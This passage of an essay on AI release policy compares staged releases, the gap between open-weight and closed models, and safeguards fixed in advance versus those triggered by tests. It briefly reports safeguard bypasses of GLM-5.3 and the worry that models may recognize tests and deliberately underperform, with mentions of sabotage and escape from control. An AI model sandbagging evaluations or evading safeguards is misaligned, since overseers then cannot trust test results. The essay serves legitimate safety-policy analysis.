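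The calculation also optimistically assumes that the developer notices every case and that users act independently. If the developer notices only one case in ten, the bound rises tenfold, to 3 in 1,000, and the trial can't rule out 300,000 cases. Users also don't act independently when someone posts a working way around the filters. Thousands of people can use it the same afternoon, so the developer can infer very little about the month after the post from a month without harm before it.

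The hardest assumption to satisfy is that early users resemble later ones. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use the model for a serious attack. That makes 1,000 attackers among 100 million users, but a random group of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including even one. A group of vetted security engineers is even less likely to include one, since vetting is meant to keep attackers out. Anthropic could therefore learn from Glasswing how well its model found flaws and how it behaved for honest users, but much less about what criminals would do with the model.

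Developers partly fill this gap by having testers attack the model as a criminal would. Before the release of Fable 5, Anthropic, the US and British governments and private groups spent thousands of hours trying to get around its safeguards. None found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

### Harms that a trial can catch

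A trial protects people only if the developer can see the harm, the harm appears before the next stage, and it can still be reversed. The GPT-4o update nearly met all three conditions. The problem was visible in the model's answers and came to light soon after the release, and OpenAI still had the old version. But restoring it could not undo any harm that users had already suffered.

A developer needs records to see how people use its model. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for its Mythos models by default, but it lets some eligible customers keep existing exemptions. It loses much of what it could learn from a trial with those customers. Even when a developer has records, they may contain only an innocent-looking request for code if someone uses the model's output elsewhere.

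Stages are also often short, and harm can take longer to notice than a stage lasts. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Google DeepMind gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to partners on September 30 and to the public on October 13. Thirteen days is probably long enough to notice that a model gives rude or broken answers, but not to notice a fraud that takes two months to prepare. Anthropic took seven months to notice its model's January break-in, even with full transcripts.

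Some harms continue after the developer withdraws the model. Closing an account doesn't return stolen medical records or stop a virus that has begun to spread. For such harms, a developer needs good evidence that the model is safe before the first stage, which the trial can supplement but not replace.

A developer can learn something from a trial before publishing a model's weights, but it has to resolve more during the trial than it would for an online service, because it can't correct mistakes after release. Trial users also use the model with its safeguards in place, whereas people who download it can remove them. Filtering hazardous subjects out of the data before training is one of the few precautions that still have some effect after the weights are published.

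### How long rivals leave for the trial

Restricting a model delays misuse only until someone else offers a similar one with fewer restrictions. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, did so in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company considered its GLM-5.3 model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German news report, Z.ai wrote that these skills had developed faster than it expected. It published the weights on August 28. The model needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, more than ordinary home computers have, but an attacker can rent a server.

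The model still lacked strong safeguards after two weeks, if tests by its rival Anthropic are right. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison. But even stronger refusals would not have lasted long once the weights were public.

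Fasano and colleagues put GLM-5.3 in the same class as Mythos Preview because both can build complete attacks on their own. By that standard, the Glasswing partners had a head start of 143 days. Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, slightly below Mythos Preview at 165 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 162, both from April. On that index, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview as of October.

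Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the same index to measure the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed ones, whose weights are private. AISI's tests in the summer showed a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that Z.ai's previous model, released in June, was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February. This agrees with the lower end of AISI's range.

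The gap in general ability is smaller. Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it as of December 3, when the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The first public closed model to score at least as high was Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, but it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

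These gaps are short compared with the time a careful release takes. A release in four six-week stages, for example, would take 24 weeks. A developer with a six-month lead could finish it, but one with a three-month lead would see an open-weight equivalent during the third stage. Raschka counts from the day a closed model became public, but rivals keep working while a model is in private trials. If Anthropic had spent two more months testing Fable 5.1 with partners, Kimi K3.1 Pro might have come out at almost the same time. Holding a model back could slow rivals who would have trained on its answers, but nobody has measured by how much.

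Raschka points out that a closed developer may have had a model for months before its public release, so its real lead could be longer than these figures suggest. Its restrictions are also still somewhat useful after an open-weight model appears, because closed models have usually improved by then. By October the best of them scored 171 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, well above GLM-5.3. An attacker who can't get into the vetted programs has to use the weaker open-weight model.

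Defenders also have to use the time a staged release gives them. By June, Anthropic's partners were finding flaws faster than anyone could confirm, report and fix them. If Mythos Preview found a flaw in a hospital's software in May and nobody had fixed it by the end of August, the hospital was still exposed when GLM-5.3 became available to download.

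## Safeguards fixed in advance compared with safeguards triggered by tests

A developer that releases a model in stages checks how the finished model behaves before letting more people use it. Leading developers also rely on capability-triggered safeguards, adding stronger protection only when tests show that a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define such thresholds, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025).

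Developers who take this approach accept much of the unpredictability argument, and measure a model's hazards after training instead of predicting them.

### From a test result to a safeguard

Anthropic published an early policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of ability and the protections each required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research center GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

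Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the changes. The policy now works roughly like this:

1. Anthropic defines thresholds. In April 2026, for example, one threshold was the point at which AI doubles the rate of AI progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace takes one year. Another covers help with making new chemical or biological weapons.
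2. It publishes a roadmap of the safety measures it plans to build.
3. It collects test results and other evidence in a Risk Report on its models, and argues from them how large the risk is.
4. Outside reviewers may examine the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, can request a review and has to approve the reviewers.
5. Anthropic decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It is free to pause, but it has dropped its earlier commitment to do so unilaterally.

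Dario Amodei has defended the changes as necessary for flexibility, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

*AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is a template for developers not yet at the leading edge. It keeps the stricter form of trigger. Once a developer's models have passed certain benchmark scores, it must run thorough tests at least every six months, and also on any model trained with at least four times as much effective compute (computation adjusted for better methods) as the last one it tested. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's abilities, it stops developing more advanced models until it can.

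### The case for waiting

Waiting for test results avoids putting strict controls on harmless models and directs effort to hazards that people have found. Amodei gives an example in the reply that Mowshowitz reprints. Anthropic put very strong biological safeguards on its models because trials measuring how much the models help people with biology had worrying results, and because it had seen and blocked possible attempts to use the models for weapons.

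Suppose a developer trains 20 models, one of which is dangerous, and strict controls cost $50 million per model. (These figures are invented.) Controlling all 20 costs $1 billion. Now suppose that tests cost $2 million per model, catch a dangerous model 90% of the time, and raise a false alarm about 10% of the harmless ones. If the developer applies strict controls only after an alarm, its expected cost in millions of dollars is

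$$20 \times 2 + 50 \times (0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 19) = 180.$$

It saves $820 million, but there is a 10% chance that the dangerous model goes without strict controls. If those controls would have prevented damage of $H$, waiting for the tests is cheaper overall only when

$$0.1 \times H < \$820 \text{ million},$$

which means that $H$ has to be below $8.2 billion. If the tests catch only half of dangerous models, the limit falls to about $1.7 billion.

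METR's template suggests that a catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Waiting for test results before adding safeguards is easy to justify for ordinary harms, but for harms on this scale it depends on how reliable the tests are.

### What the tests can miss

A model that completes a dangerous task in testing clearly has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may not have tried hard enough to bring it out. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or letting it make several attempts, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

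Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a safety margin, partly because ability is an imperfect stand-in for risk. Under Anthropic's first policy, tests were supposed to leave a margin of a sixfold increase in scale before a model became dangerous. But in 2024 the company found that its techniques couldn't predict this margin with confidence, and in one subject it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

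A model may also recognize a test and deliberately do badly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this kind of problem among its limitations, noting that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and might recognize tests more often than it believes.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could not rule out, as clearly as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed this threshold.

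When safeguards are triggered by tests, much depends on what a developer does with an unclear result. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50 and a model scores 44, give or take 10. A developer that requires proof of danger before adding protections would add none, while a developer that requires proof of safety before leaving them out would add them. As models approach the thresholds, more results will be unclear, and a developer that requires proof of safety will end up adding protections to almost every new leading model. Its policy will then differ little from a fixed safeguard.

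Anthropic has already fixed a safeguard in advance for one hazard. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out "is becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future leading model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not tests showed that the model had crossed the threshold.

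Outside reviewers have doubts about the measurements too. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August report's case that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or the alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report.

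Limited ability becomes a weaker reason for confidence with each new model. And if the methods would probably miss a higher risk, a reassuring result is weak evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the methods give a reassuring result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. (These percentages are also invented.) After a reassuring result, the chance that the risk is high is

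$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 0.086,$$

or 8.6%, barely lower than before. To get the chance down to 1%, the methods would have to miss a high risk no more than about 9% of the time. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control.

A developer and an outside evaluator can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when they see much of the same evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that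 it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Other outsiders can do little to settle such a disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what it showed.

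If a developer uses one test result to decide how strict to make its security, filters and access rules, an error in that result can make all three fail together.

### How late a triggered safeguard arrives

Some safeguards take much longer to build than others. Assume that tests give three months' warning before a model becomes dangerous, and that a secure facility for its weights takes two years. If the developer starts building when the warning comes, the facility opens

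$$24 - 3 = 21$$

months after the model becomes dangerous. Both figures are assumptions, but two years is plausible given what the draft SL5 standard demands of buildings and chips.

If the computation used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, those runs will be about 17 times as large when the facility opens 21 months later. Open-weight models have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones, so by then anyone could probably download a model as capable as the one that set off the warning. The facility would protect the developer's later models, but it would open too late to protect that one.

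Three months' warning may even be optimistic. Let $m$ be the time a developer's models take to get from the warning level to the dangerous level, and $i$ the time between tests. In the worst case a model passes the warning level just after a test, and the warning is only

$$m - i.$$

If $m$ is nine months and the developer tests every six months, the worst-case warning is three months. If progress then doubles in speed, $m$ falls to four and a half months and the worst-case warning becomes minus one and a half months, meaning the developer would discover the danger six weeks after it began.

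In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, so they may improve much more between tests than before. The tests are also getting harder to do well, according to a November update from METR by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

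A developer could set the warning level lower. To get 24 months' warning with a test every six months, it would need a level that its models pass 30 months before they become dangerous. At the doubled speed, models make as much progress in 30 months as they used to make in five years. Nearly every large model would cross such a low level, so the trigger would again work much like a fixed safeguard.

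METR's template is meant to give more warning by using forecasts. Before each larger training run, the developer has to argue in writing that the new model won't cross a dangerous threshold without the matching protections in place, and a third party has to approve the argument. The decision is therefore made before training, but it depends on forecasts that the unpredictability argument gives reason to doubt.

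The developer could also stop and wait for the facility. A 21-month pause would be hard to sustain while rivals kept going, and the model that set off the warning would still need protection. The developer could lock that model's weights in a vault on disconnected disks, but then couldn't use or sell it.

Timing matters much less for safeguards that are mostly software. A developer that has already built a stricter filter can turn it on within days. Anthropic could activate ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 partly because it had prepared. Seven months earlier, it had published its plans for these protections and already had many of the security measures in place.

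Anthropic also changed its planned security standard eight days before the release that required it. The amended policy excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 security had to withstand, whereas the earlier version had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for states. Anthropic described the revision as minor, but a developer that writes its own triggers can change the required protection when a model is about to meet one.

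### What strict controls cost

Applying strict controls to every model would avoid these delays but would have drawbacks. There are few good figures on their size, but there are examples of each main kind.

Strict controls slow research. Cotra writes that after the incidents of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, to improve safety. Strictness explains only part of this slowdown, because the companies were fixing controls that had been too weak. Isolated networks and separate research teams would slow work on every model, including those that turned out to be harmless.

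If every developer had to keep its weights private, outside researchers would lose access to them and would need the developer's permission to study a model's inner workings. Wei and colleagues could examine the inner workings of the genome model Evo 2 because its developers had published the weights. Vetted programs can also shut out researchers who work alone, as the attack-testing levels of Anthropic's cybersecurity program do.

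The public would also lose benefits, as many organizations did when Anthropic left them out of its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. Amodei lists the delay of Mythos and the strong biological safeguards among steps that he says were very costly to the company. He was answering a critic, so he had reason to stress the sacrifice, but blocking legitimate biology questions plausibly does lose customers.

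Some safeguards burden developers far more than others. Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data was a very small burden for O'Brien and colleagues, while a tight limit on data leaving the building could make it impossible to sell a model to the public. It would therefore be odd to require both safeguards for every model, or to make both wait for tests.

### A fixed minimum with additions after tests

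METR's template combines the two approaches. Some measures apply from the start, such as tests that take little effort to run and regular forecasts of when models will cross the thresholds. Stricter measures follow if a model scores too high or if the developer has specially trained it on chemical or biological data. Anyone can check the second condition from the training plan, and it catches small specialized models that would score badly on general tests.

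A stronger version would include actual safeguards in the part that applies from the start. That part could cover every model whose planned computation exceeds a set threshold, like those already in law, and specialized biological models of any size. A safeguard belongs there if it takes years to build, if a developer can't add it after training, or if it imposes little burden when the model turns out to be harmless. Safeguards that a developer can switch on quickly, but that make a model much less useful, can usually wait for test results.

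| Safeguard | Fixed minimum for all large models | What tests can change |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Protection against criminals and insiders, with buildings and chips that allow an upgrade | Full isolation of the most capable models |
| Data filtering | Removal of a few narrow subjects, such as weapons biology | Return of material that proves harmless |
| Limits on affordances | No internet access by default, and passwords that expire | Stronger isolation, or wider permissions |
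| Limits on computation | A maximum size for the next run | Permission for a larger run |
| Release | Private weights and a small first group of users | Extra filters, wider access, or publication of the weights |

Several entries in the right-hand column loosen a safeguard instead of tightening it. Starting with strict controls and loosening them after testing is safer when tests are late, because the delay only keeps a harmless model restricted for longer. Starting with weak controls would leave a dangerous model poorly protected until it was tested. Neither order helps if the test is wrong, so a developer needs much stronger evidence before taking a step it can't reverse, such as publishing the weights.

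The fixed part also makes the triggered part faster. If the buildings, chips and staff were already prepared, a developer could aim to finish the triggered part in six months, the SL5 Task Force's target. With three months' warning, it would be three months late instead of 21, and it could plausibly keep a model in storage for those three months.
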